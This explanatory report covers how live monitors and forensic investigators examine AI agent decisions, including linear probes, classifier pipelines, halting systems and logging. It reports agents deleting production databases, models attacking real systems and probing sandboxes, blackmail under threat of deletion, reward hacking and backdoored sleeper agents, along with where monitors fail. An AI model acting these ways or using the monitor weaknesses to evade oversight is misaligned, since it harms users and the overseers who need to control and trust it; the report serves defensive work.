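# What Investigators and Live Monitors Need to Know About an AI Agent's Decisions

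## Two jobs: stopping an agent and explaining it afterwards

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. Companies let agents edit code, issue refunds and manage servers, and some of these actions are irreversible. Two groups therefore want to understand an agent's decisions. The people running the agent want to stop a harmful action in the seconds before it takes effect. Investigators want to establish afterwards what the agent did and why, sometimes well enough to convince a regulator or a court. Both groups rely on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) and on record-keeping, but they need different things from each.

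In an invented case, an engineer at a company that sells concert tickets tells an agent to free up disk space on the test servers, then goes home. The agent lists the storage volumes it can reach with its credentials and finds a large one named "cust-old". At 02:13 it writes a command to delete the volume. The command runs at 02:14 and deletes the live customer database.

The run leaves a transcript, the ordered record of the engineer's instruction, the agent's reasoning text, its tool calls and their results. Researchers call the reasoning text the chain of thought. Here it includes the remark that "cust-old" looks like a leftover copy. That may or may not be why the agent deleted it, because a chain of thought can omit or misstate the causes of an action. The run also produced activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). These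 were lost moments after the network computed them at 02:13, unless someone had arranged to store them.

A live monitor judges an agent's actions while the agent runs and can block, pause or alert. At 02:13 it needed only the pending command, the engineer's request and the knowledge that a deleted volume cannot be recovered, but it needed them within seconds. A forensic investigation establishes what an agent did in an incident, why, and how certain those findings are. It starts a week later and needs much more information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups this information into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. For the ticket company, that means the full transcript, the exact model version and its settings, the permissions that came with the credential, and a copy of the file system as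 it stood at 02:13.

Something similar happened in April 2026. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

In practice, the job of stopping an agent falls to software, because nine seconds is too short for most people to step in and people are seldom watching anyway. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely followed their agents in real time, perhaps because they mostly handed over small tasks and checked the results. Asking a person to approve each command does not reliably stop dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an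 experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval requests of a coding session. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, but ordinary users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also approve 97% of permission requests.

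### Four meanings of "why did it do that?"

A week after the deletion, everyone at the ticket company is asking why the agent did it. They may be asking any of four things:

1. What happened?
2. What in the context triggered it?
3. Did the agent know that the action was unwanted?
4. What in training produced the tendency?

Investigators can learn from records which command ran, on which volume, under whose credential, and what it destroyed. These facts can still surprise the system's owners. PocketOS lost its recent backups along with its database because both were on the same volume. Crane, who spoke for the company, told Information Age that he had not known this, though the hosting provider's documentation mentioned it. The newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old.

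The search for a trigger starts from the agent's input. The trigger might be the phrase "free up disk space", the name "cust-old", or an error message two steps earlier. Because a model's output is partly random, a trigger usually changes how often a behaviour occurs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on how to investigate alarming behaviour by AI models, cites an example from Hopman and colleagues, who studied models that blackmail people when faced with deletion. One line of the prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to go on pursuing its goals. Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs with that line and 18% without it. The line was a strong trigger, but it doesn't explain the blackmail in the runs that lacked it.

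*If we had a misalignment warning shot* borrows Shah and colleagues' distinction between a mistake, where the system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment, where the system knew that the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway. The word "knew" needs some care when applied to a neural network. The post acknowledges that models may not have coherent, human-like motives, and it treats a motive as any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts.

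The deletion doesn't show whether the agent was confused or acting deliberately, since the command would be the same either way. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper, starts from this problem and supplies six environments in which models behave alarmingly, so that investigators can practise. The agent's own explanation doesn't resolve the question either. When someone asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it produced what Crane called "a written confession", listing the safety rules it had broken. A model can produce such a list by reading its own transcript afterwards, whether or not those rules played any part in its processing beforehand.

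Anthropic made a related error. During cybersecurity exercises, its models attacked real systems on the internet, which a misconfiguration had left within reach. The company first reported that the models had apparently believed the targets were simulated, since statements to that effect appeared regularly in their chains of thought. It later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company in its reasoning but assumed that it was permitted to attack it. When Anthropic added clues to the transcript that nobody had authorised the attack and reran the model from that point, it went ahead much less often. So the model had recognised that the target was real, but apparently not that the attack was unwanted. Anthropic still judged the behaviour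 reckless because the model almost never checked.

Training explains behaviour differently from a trigger. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) draws a philosophical distinction between triggering causes and structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes, the reason moving the mouse has that effect. For an agent, the volume's name may be the trigger, and training is a large part of why such a name led to a deletion. Ezell and colleagues draw a similar line between contextual factors, such as inputs and tools, and system factors, such as training data. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because Ezell and colleagues count the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as a system factor, although it is also part of the context in every run.

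A structuring cause can outlast the incident that exposed it. OpenAI found that its models mentioned goblins and gremlins far too often, and it removed a reward signal that favoured goblins from the training process. But GPT-5.5 was already in training before OpenAI found the root cause, and staff who tested the new model immediately noticed the same habit. A harmful habit, such as deleting whatever looks old, could pass from one model to the next in the same way. The search for a root cause can also fail. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched its training data and production models for the origin of the biased reasoning it had seen, but could not identify a single root cause.

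A live monitor usually doesn't fully answer any of the four questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier from the experiment above, which judges risky actions before they run. The post lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it may be overeager, it may be mistaken about what a command will affect, an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page it read, or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. In all four cases, the response is to block the action.

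The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised this particular action, and this is where it is weakest. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but mistaken an earlier remark for consent. It uses only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to decide. Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning so that a persuasive rationalisation cannot sway the verdict, and tool results because hostile instructions usually enter through them. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of the thing it is about to delete or made it up, which an investigator would want to know early on.

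### The two jobs compared

| | Live monitor | Forensic investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds, before the action runs | Days to months |
| Number of cases | Every action that could do damage | One incident, or a few |
| Cost per case | Low enough to pay on every action | High: skilled staff and many reruns of the model |
| Tolerance for false alarms | Low as a rate, but each one is cheap | Very low, because each one blames the wrong cause or the wrong party |
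| Access to weights and environment | The environment is live; weights only if the operator runs the model itself | The environment has changed; weights often stay with the developer |
| Form of output | Allow, block, pause or alert | A written account with its evidence, confidence and gaps |
| Degree of proof | A score above a threshold | A cause that holds up when others challenge it |

False alarms in live monitoring disrupt users, and false alarms in investigations waste investigators' time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the trade-off in setting a monitor's threshold. A strict threshold interrupts harmless work and erodes users' trust, while a lax one lets harmful actions through. Anthropic's classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones, though the second figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly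 be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. At 0.4%, ten thousand harmless actions produce forty false blocks. Anthropic can accept this because each false block leads to a single retry, in which the agent usually finds another way. Forty mistaken investigations of a week each would take one person most of a year. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* therefore places forensics late in the process and reserves it for the most suspicious incidents that monitoring finds.

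Investigators sometimes have to search as many transcripts as a live monitor would, when they need to find out whether an incident was the only one. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the internet, but missed one. It then widened the search to about 481 million. As in live monitoring, the volume called for a first pass that used little compute. This pass looked for signs such as public web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed.

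The row on access refers to what an investigator can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigations on this basis. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data, and typically belongs to the developer. The ticket company has grey-box access, which covers logs, prompts and tool calls but not the model's internals. A regulator often begins with black-box access, which means inputs and outputs only. Evidence also disappears over time. Activations are lost first, and the exact text the model was given is lost when the request ends unless someone logged it. The weights and training data last longest and are often the best evidence of where a tendency came from, but they usually stay with the developer, out of reach of the party that first suffered the harm. A live monitor operates at the only moment when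 all of this evidence exists, but has little use for most of it.

### A correlation or a cause

The main difference is in the last row of the table. A monitor may act on any correlation that predicts harm. If nine in ten of the volume deletions that agents attempt after midnight are harmful, a monitor can block them all without anyone knowing why the pattern holds. An investigator cannot offer that pattern as the reason for a particular deletion. The investigator needs a cause, tested for instance by changing one part of the transcript and rerunning the model, and a record that others can check. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include this in their definition of forensics, which requires findings to withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute.

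A model that is good at one job may not be good at the other. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested both on the same 62 failed runs, in which small agents mishandled refunds, recalls and stock reports in a simulated online shop. In the after-the-fact test, a model read a whole run, knowing it had failed, and named one step and a replacement action. In the live test, the model saw each irreversible action before it ran and could replace one, without knowing how the run would end. This test also included 25 runs that were heading for success. The score was the percentage of continuations that succeeded after the replacement, minus the percentage that succeeded after rerunning the original action from the same point.

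OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points on the after-the-fact test, among the best results, but 30.6 on the live test, the lowest of five supervisors. In the live test, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, so the agent still made the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. This gap is a reason to test the two skills separately, but it doesn't prove that they always diverge, since the three other models that took both tests showed no clear gap. Even the after-the-fact test falls short of forensics, because it gives credit for any replacement that rescues the run, including one that doesn't address the original cause.

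A monitor also sometimes needs to know why an agent acted, because the cause affects which defences will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code overseeing it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the system faster, a simple text filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive defences. The same applies to the ticket company. If its agent misread a name, the company can rename its volumes and hold deletions for approval. If the agent recognised the live database and deleted it anyway, the filter would stop only the commands that somebody had thought to list.

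## What a live monitor needs

A filter for listed commands is quick to write, but catching dangerous commands that nobody listed requires a monitor that generalises from examples. Developers now build these monitors in two ways. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations of the agent's own model and outputs a score for one property. A language-model monitor is a second AI model that reads what the agent writes and does, then returns a verdict. In the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2026, a probe scores everything and a language model examines what the probe flags.

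### How a linear probe works

Suppose the ticket company runs its agent on its own hardware and wants to know, at every moment, whether the agent is about to destroy data. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of several thousand activations. Call the list at one chosen layer h. A linear probe holds one weight for each activation, in a list w of the same length, and one extra number b. It computes

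score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The dot product w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Adding b gives the logit, z, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts it to a score between 0 and 1. For example, with three activations instead of thousands, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, the logit is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1 and the score is 0.73. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score rises the further h lies along it.

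To find w and b, a developer needs examples with known answers. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline method of fitting a logistic regression to one layer's activations on a labelled dataset. For the ticket company, the dataset might be a few thousand agent commands, labelled 1 if they destroy data and 0 otherwise. The developer runs them through the model, saves h for each, and adjusts w and b, leaving the model itself unchanged, to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. If p is the probe's score, the penalty is −log p for an example labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for an example labelled 0. A destructive command that scores 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.1, and one that scores 0.01 gets a penalty of 4.6. Each adjustment shifts w by a small multiple of (y − p)h, where y is the label. This moves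 w towards the activations of destructive commands that scored too low and away from those of harmless commands that scored too high.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses a shortcut that needs no fitting. It computes a direction for reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task, by taking the difference between the average activations on two kinds of simple synthetic code example.

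A command runs to a dozen tokens and a transcript can run to a million, so the monitor has to combine many token scores into one. Averaging them fails on long inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of the attacks in very long prompts full of computer code, because a few suspicious tokens barely move the average. Taking the maximum finds the suspicious passage, but longer texts have more chances of a stray high score, and one of their maximum-based probes flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. They settled on taking a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeping the highest. This probe, which also passes the activations through a small neural network first, missed 3% of the long attacks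 and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

A monitor that can interrupt an answer partway needs a running score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, uses a moving average. Each new value is α times the latest logit plus (1 − α) times the previous average, where α is a fixed fraction, so the system only has to store one number between tokens.

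The labels used to train such a probe describe whole conversations. A conversation that ends in harm may open with the same harmless sentences as one that doesn't, so ordinary training would push the score for those sentences towards 0.5. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's penalty by the exponential of its own averaged logit. Tokens that the probe already rates harmless then have almost no effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation incurs a large penalty. This suits a system in which a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

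The last step is to compare the combined score with a threshold. The developer sets the threshold on a separate batch of labelled examples, after deciding how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. These weights suit a chatbot with millions of ordinary users. A company whose agent can delete its customer database would presumably give missed attacks more weight.

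The probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes h to produce its next token. The probe adds one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues put the total at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Only whoever runs the model has access to h. If the ticket company rents its agent over the internet, it has to monitor text unless the provider runs the probe for it.

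### Monitors that are language models

A language-model monitor receives all or part of the transcript, along with instructions on what to look for. The company can change what it looks for by editing a sentence of those instructions, whereas a new probe needs new labelled examples. But the company pays for every token the monitor reads and has to wait for its verdict. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a model as capable as the agent's to monitor every interaction could double the cost of running the agent.

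| | Probe | Language model reading tool calls | Language model reading the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Almost none: the score arrives with the token | The call waits while a second model reads and answers | Similar, but the monitor can start while the agent is still reasoning |
| Cost | Close to nothing | A second model's running costs | Usually more, because there is more text to read |
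| Coverage | Every token, for properties chosen in advance, on models whose activations are available | Anything the instructions describe, for any agent whose calls the company can intercept | The same, if the provider reveals the reasoning |
| What it can miss | Harm unlike the training examples, or harm that the model does not represent as harm | The purpose of a call that looks routine | Causes that the reasoning omits or misstates |

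Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a monitor. Each missed 8.6% of short attacks. The probe missed half as many long attacks as Flash and raised half as many false alarms on harmless security questions. Flash did better where the text needed more interpretation. It missed 14% of attacks that emerged over several turns of conversation, compared with 26% for the probe, and 21% of disguised attacks, compared with 42%. These results are for requests from users, and an agent that goes wrong on its own may look quite different.

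The evidence on agents is thinner. Goodfire looked for reward hacking in three open models on three common benchmarks and found it in 50–96% of runs. Its probes caught cases that language models reading the chain of thought had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is what one would expect if agents sometimes leave the relevant reasoning out of their text.

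Probes for deception have their own blind spot, because they assume that a model hiding its aims must carry some internal sign of the deception. Anthropic tested this idea on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that appears only after a trigger, using simple linear probes trained on small, generic datasets. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that these probes fail on a model that believes its harmful behaviour is right, because it has no inner conflict to detect. Haralambiev also proves that no probe with a practical running time can do much better than chance on such a model once its beliefs are complex enough, as when the triggers for its behaviour look random to any efficient test.

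Training may never produce beliefs that complex, but the simpler argument applies to the ticket company. If its agent really believed "cust-old" was a leftover copy, there was no deception for a probe to detect at 02:13, though a probe for destructive commands might still have fired.

Because probes and language models tend to fail on different inputs, a combination can outperform both. Cunningham and colleagues found that a language-model classifier's scores agreed more with another such classifier's than with a probe's, and that averaging a probe's score with a classifier's worked better than using either alone. Their final system runs a probe on every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. They tested the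 system on a month of real traffic without letting it refuse any queries. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

Its predecessor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The improvement in refusals is smaller in the later paper's own comparison, where the older design refused 0.073% of queries and a two-stage system without a probe refused only 0.036%. The probe's clearest benefit is lower cost, about one-eighth that of the two-stage system. The new system also held up best under attack. Paid testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, though a single failure leaves the true rate uncertain.

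Kramár and colleagues use the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and send only the cases in between to a language model. When they sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars overlap.

### Blocking, halting and reviewing afterwards

A monitor that reviews a tool call before it runs can prevent harm, because the call waits for the verdict, while a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards can only limit harm or discover it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists these under separate headings, "blocking interventions" and "asynchronous monitoring". The blocking interventions include AI-assisted review of proposed code changes, sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and classifiers. A code change can often wait an hour for approval, so a slow and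 thorough monitor can still block it. But an agent running hundreds of shell commands needs an answer to each within seconds.

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. After the incidents in which its models attacked real systems, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published that August, described a new classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also put a version into its higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, because training changes a model's behaviour in response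 to whatever earns or loses it reward.

Anthropic also kept reviewing transcripts after the fact. It ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to outside systems, though it found misconfigurations that models had used. Reviewers can go back over the same transcripts with a new question, while a blocking classifier evaluates each action only once, using the definitions of harm it has at the time.

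Monitors can also look at a whole run. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could submit code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A monitor that judges each action separately may find nothing wrong with most of the steps. OpenAI concludes that monitors have to consider the whole trajectory of agents that work for hours or days.

OpenAI's system uses fast and slow methods in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the probes run at every token the model generates, while the later stages examine tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. The company aims to issue an alert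 within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If these teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is sensible to pause an agent because of an unresolved flag, but not to blame it on that basis.

OpenAI estimates that all this uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors (running models rather than training them). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors.

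Once somebody decides to intervene, they need a way to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model generates output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of the decision. OpenAI presented its wider safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the halt acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The system caches each permission to generate, which causes a delay that OpenAI is working to eliminate. If Control Room goes down, model output stops.

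A halt is much slower than a block. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a 35-second halt would have come 26 seconds too late even if someone had ordered it as the deletion began. Halts suit runs that last for hours, where deciding to halt can take far longer than the halt itself. On September 20, 2026, a configuration fault let an agent in training at OpenAI send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours.

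### Nine real alarms among ten thousand

Much of the delay in responding to alarms comes from checking them, and most alarms are false even when the monitor is good. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The company's monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A second monitor then checks each alarm, passing on 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

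| | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
| After the second check | 8.1 | About 100 | 7.5% |

At ten minutes per alarm, checking the first monitor's alarms would take about 1,670 hours a day, enough work for more than 200 people. Adding the second check reduces this to 18 hours, which two or three people could manage. But the company then misses 1.9 harmful actions a day on average, instead of one.

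Bayes' rule gives the same result and makes it easier to try other numbers. The odds that an action is harmful start at about one in a million. Each alarm multiplies them by the monitor's catch rate divided by its false positive rate. The first monitor's alarm multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, which brings them to 0.0009. The second monitor's alarm then multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, which brings them to 0.081, or a probability of 7.5%. Raising the first monitor's catch rate from 90% to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting its false positive rate to a tenth would multiply the odds by ten.

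The calculation assumes that the two monitors err independently. If the second monitor tends to wrongly flag the same harmless actions as the first, more than 100 false alarms will remain. Overlap helps with harmful actions, though, because the ones the first monitor catches may be the obvious ones, which the second will also catch. The independence of errors therefore matters, and Cunningham and colleagues found more of it between a probe and a language model than between two language models.

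Their system also provides a rough check on the invented numbers. It would have escalated 5.5% of all queries and refused 0.05%, or a little under 1% of those the probe flagged. But escalating 5.5% of 10 million actions would send 550,000 to the second check. Even if the first monitor caught all 10 harmful actions, the second check would forward 9 of them along with about 5,500 false alarms. That many refusals would be acceptable in a chatbot, but people could not check that many alarms, which may be why OpenAI has two more automated stages between its model-based reviewer and its staff.

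Each extra stage can also discard a real alarm. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic for not reporting how often synthetic attack transcripts reach a human reviewer, only how often its monitors flag them. In the example, 90% are flagged and 81% reach a reviewer. GovAI also asks companies to publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor, since a monitor that catches 81% of harmful actions on half the traffic catches about 40% overall.

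Outsiders currently have few ways to check such figures. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to test specific claims, such as whether monitors cover every internal deployment, would detect a rogue deployment, and are trustworthy. Their trustworthiness needs testing because developers often build monitors from their own models.

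### Why a high score explains little

Suppose the ticket company's probe had output 0.97 as its agent wrote the deletion command. That score would have justified blocking the command, but it wouldn't have explained why the agent wrote it, because the probe would have scored just as high if the engineer had explicitly ordered the deletion.

A probe learns whatever pattern separates its two sets of labelled training examples. That pattern may be the model's own representation of destroying data, or something that tends to accompany data destruction, such as the word "delete". The meaning of a probe's score also depends on the labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on another classifier's scores, so a high score means roughly that the other classifier would have given a high score too.

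Goodfire tried to rule out that its reward-hacking signal was an accidental pattern by finding the passages of internet text that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast. Another described an AI system that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image. The signal seems to represent something like gaming a measure, across very different subjects.

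This is good evidence about what the signal represents, but it doesn't establish that the signal makes the model cheat. A probe estimates the probability that a label applies, given h. A causal claim is about what the agent would have done if h had been different and everything else the same, and running a probe doesn't change h. The model may compute a property without using it to choose its next action.

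Researchers can test the causal claim by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues did this on 16 models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. They tried to switch the backdoors off by steering along a probe direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's work on sleeper agents, but this worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. The result shows that a natural candidate for a cause can fail the test, but it doesn't prove that the probed property plays no part, because these were not the models that Anthropic had probed and the behaviour might depend on several directions at once.

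After its incidents, Anthropic also described containment and monitoring as critical for catching dangerous actions, but said they do not explain why its models took those actions.

### What to save at each alarm

An alarm still gives a later inquiry a timestamped record of what the monitor registered and what people did about it, provided that the monitor saves enough to interpret it. Five items would cover most needs:

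- **Score.** The ticket company should keep the score for each token as well as the combined one, so that investigators can see whether it jumped at the volume's name or had been climbing for several steps.
- **Threshold.** A score of 0.97 against a threshold of 0.5 means that the monitor was working as intended. Against a threshold of 0.98 it means that someone chose a setting that let the deletion through.
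- **Monitor version.** Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and found that individual results varied substantially. Two probes with the same design and training data can therefore disagree about the same command. The record should also identify the agent's model, because a probe fits the activations of one particular model.
- **Input seen.** If the monitor received only the engineer's message and the command, investigators cannot fault it for missing a warning in a file that the agent had read. For a language-model monitor, the input includes the instructions it was working from.
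- **Action taken.** This covers whether the monitor blocked, paused or only alerted, who received the alert, when they opened it and what they decided. OpenAI could reconstruct the delays of September 20 only because it had such times.

A company could also save the combined score for every action that raised no alarm. At four bytes each, 10 million scores a day take up 40 megabytes. Without them, investigators at the ticket company couldn't tell whether the monitor had scored the deletion at 0.4 or had crashed at midnight.

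## Recording what the agent saw and did

Investigators can see from the monitor's scores when an alarm rose and by how much, but they need a record of the run to find out what information the agent was using at the time. The company has to decide what to record before it knows which incident it will have to explain.

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the information that would test each one. They borrow the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators follow an accident from the pilot's mistake back to the conditions of the flight and the practices of the airline. For agents, they look for cognitive errors as well as system and contextual factors:

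- **System factors** stay the same from run to run. Besides training data and the system prompt, they include the scaffold, which is the ordinary code that assembles the model's input, passes on its tool calls and returns the results.
- **Contextual factors** belong to one run, and include the wording of the task as well as the agent's inputs and tools.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in what the agent did with all this. It may overlook something, misread its significance, choose badly, or carry out a good choice wrongly. The term describes visible behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

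Suppose the storage service had marked "cust-old" as in use, and the ticket company's agent deleted it anyway. The scaffold may have cut off the list of volumes after fifty lines, so the mark never reached the model (a system factor). The service may show such marks only to administrators (a contextual factor). Or the mark may have been in the model's input and the agent overlooked it (a cognitive error). The command is identical in all three cases, but an investigator can tell them apart by comparing the list the service sent with the list the model received. If only the service's copy has the mark, the scaffold dropped it. If neither copy has it, the service didn't send it. If both have it, the agent had the information and didn't act on it. A log with only one of the two copies can't reliably distinguish the cases, which is a good reason to follow Ezell and colleagues' advice to log the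 inputs and outputs of every component.

They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. It is unclear from the public advisories whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

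### What a sufficient record contains

Each item below answers a question about the deletion that the other items cannot answer reliably.

| What to record | Question that goes unanswered without it |
|---|---|
| Complete model input at every step | What information did the agent have when it wrote the command? |
| Raw model output, including any reasoning | Did the model write this command, or did the scaffold alter it? |
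| Tool calls with arguments and results | Which volume did the command name, and did the service return a warning? |
| Memory and retrieved documents | Where did the agent get the idea that "cust-old" was a leftover copy? |
| File-system snapshots | What was on the volume, and did it match the agent's description? |
| Model and scaffold versions | Did a recent update introduce the behaviour, and who else is running it? |
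| Sampling settings | How much randomness was there in the choice of each token? |
| Permissions | Who gave an agent working on test servers access to live data? |
| A timestamp for every action | Did the warning arrive before the deletion or after it? |

The complete input is the easiest item to get wrong, because the engineer's message can be mistaken for all of it. The model also received the system prompt, descriptions of its tools, notes from memory and the results of earlier calls. On long runs, many scaffolds replace the older part of the conversation with a summary to save space. If the engineer had written "leave anything starting with cust alone" and the summary dropped it, a log of the original conversation would make the agent look disobedient. The company therefore needs to save the exact text it sent to the model at each step, not just the material used to assemble it.

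Snapshots matter because a tool's result describes only part of the environment. Ezell and colleagues ask for the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Logs need sequence numbers or shared identifiers as well as timestamps, because two machines' clocks can disagree enough to make two events appear in the wrong order.

Much of this material is sensitive. Ezell and colleagues propose putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the complete logs for investigators who ask for them.

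To examine system factors, investigators also need evidence from long before the run. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that an AI system leaves over its whole life, because investigators often don't know which ones to look for. The catalogue includes checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the code that prepared the training data, and old test results. Staeves and colleagues deliberately leave the stages of the system's life unordered and advise investigators to search all of them, whichever stage the suspected crime occurred in. For the ticket company, that means asking the developer early whether such material still exists.

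### Linking each action to its sources

Logs are much more useful when they also preserve the connections between entries. A provenance record links each action to the inputs, model version, permissions and people it came from. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard represents such a record as a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a message or a command. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or generates entities. An agent, in PROV's sense, is anyone or anything responsible for an activity, such as a person, a company or a piece of software.

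The deletion would produce a graph like this:

| Activity | Entities it used | Entities it generated | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First model call | Engineer's message, system prompt | Request to list volumes | AI agent, on behalf of the engineer |
| 2. Listing | Request, credential | List of volumes | Storage service |
| 3. Second model call | Engineer's message, system prompt, list | Reasoning text, deletion command | AI agent, on behalf of the engineer |
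| 4. Permission check | Command, credential | Approval | Storage service |
| 5. Deletion | Command, approval, volume "cust-old" | Confirmation | Storage service, on behalf of the AI agent |

An investigator reads the graph backwards. The deletion used a command, the second model call generated the command, and that call used a list of volumes obtained with a particular credential. The credential has a history too, so the graph can lead to the administrator who took no part in the run but had created the credential months earlier with too much access.

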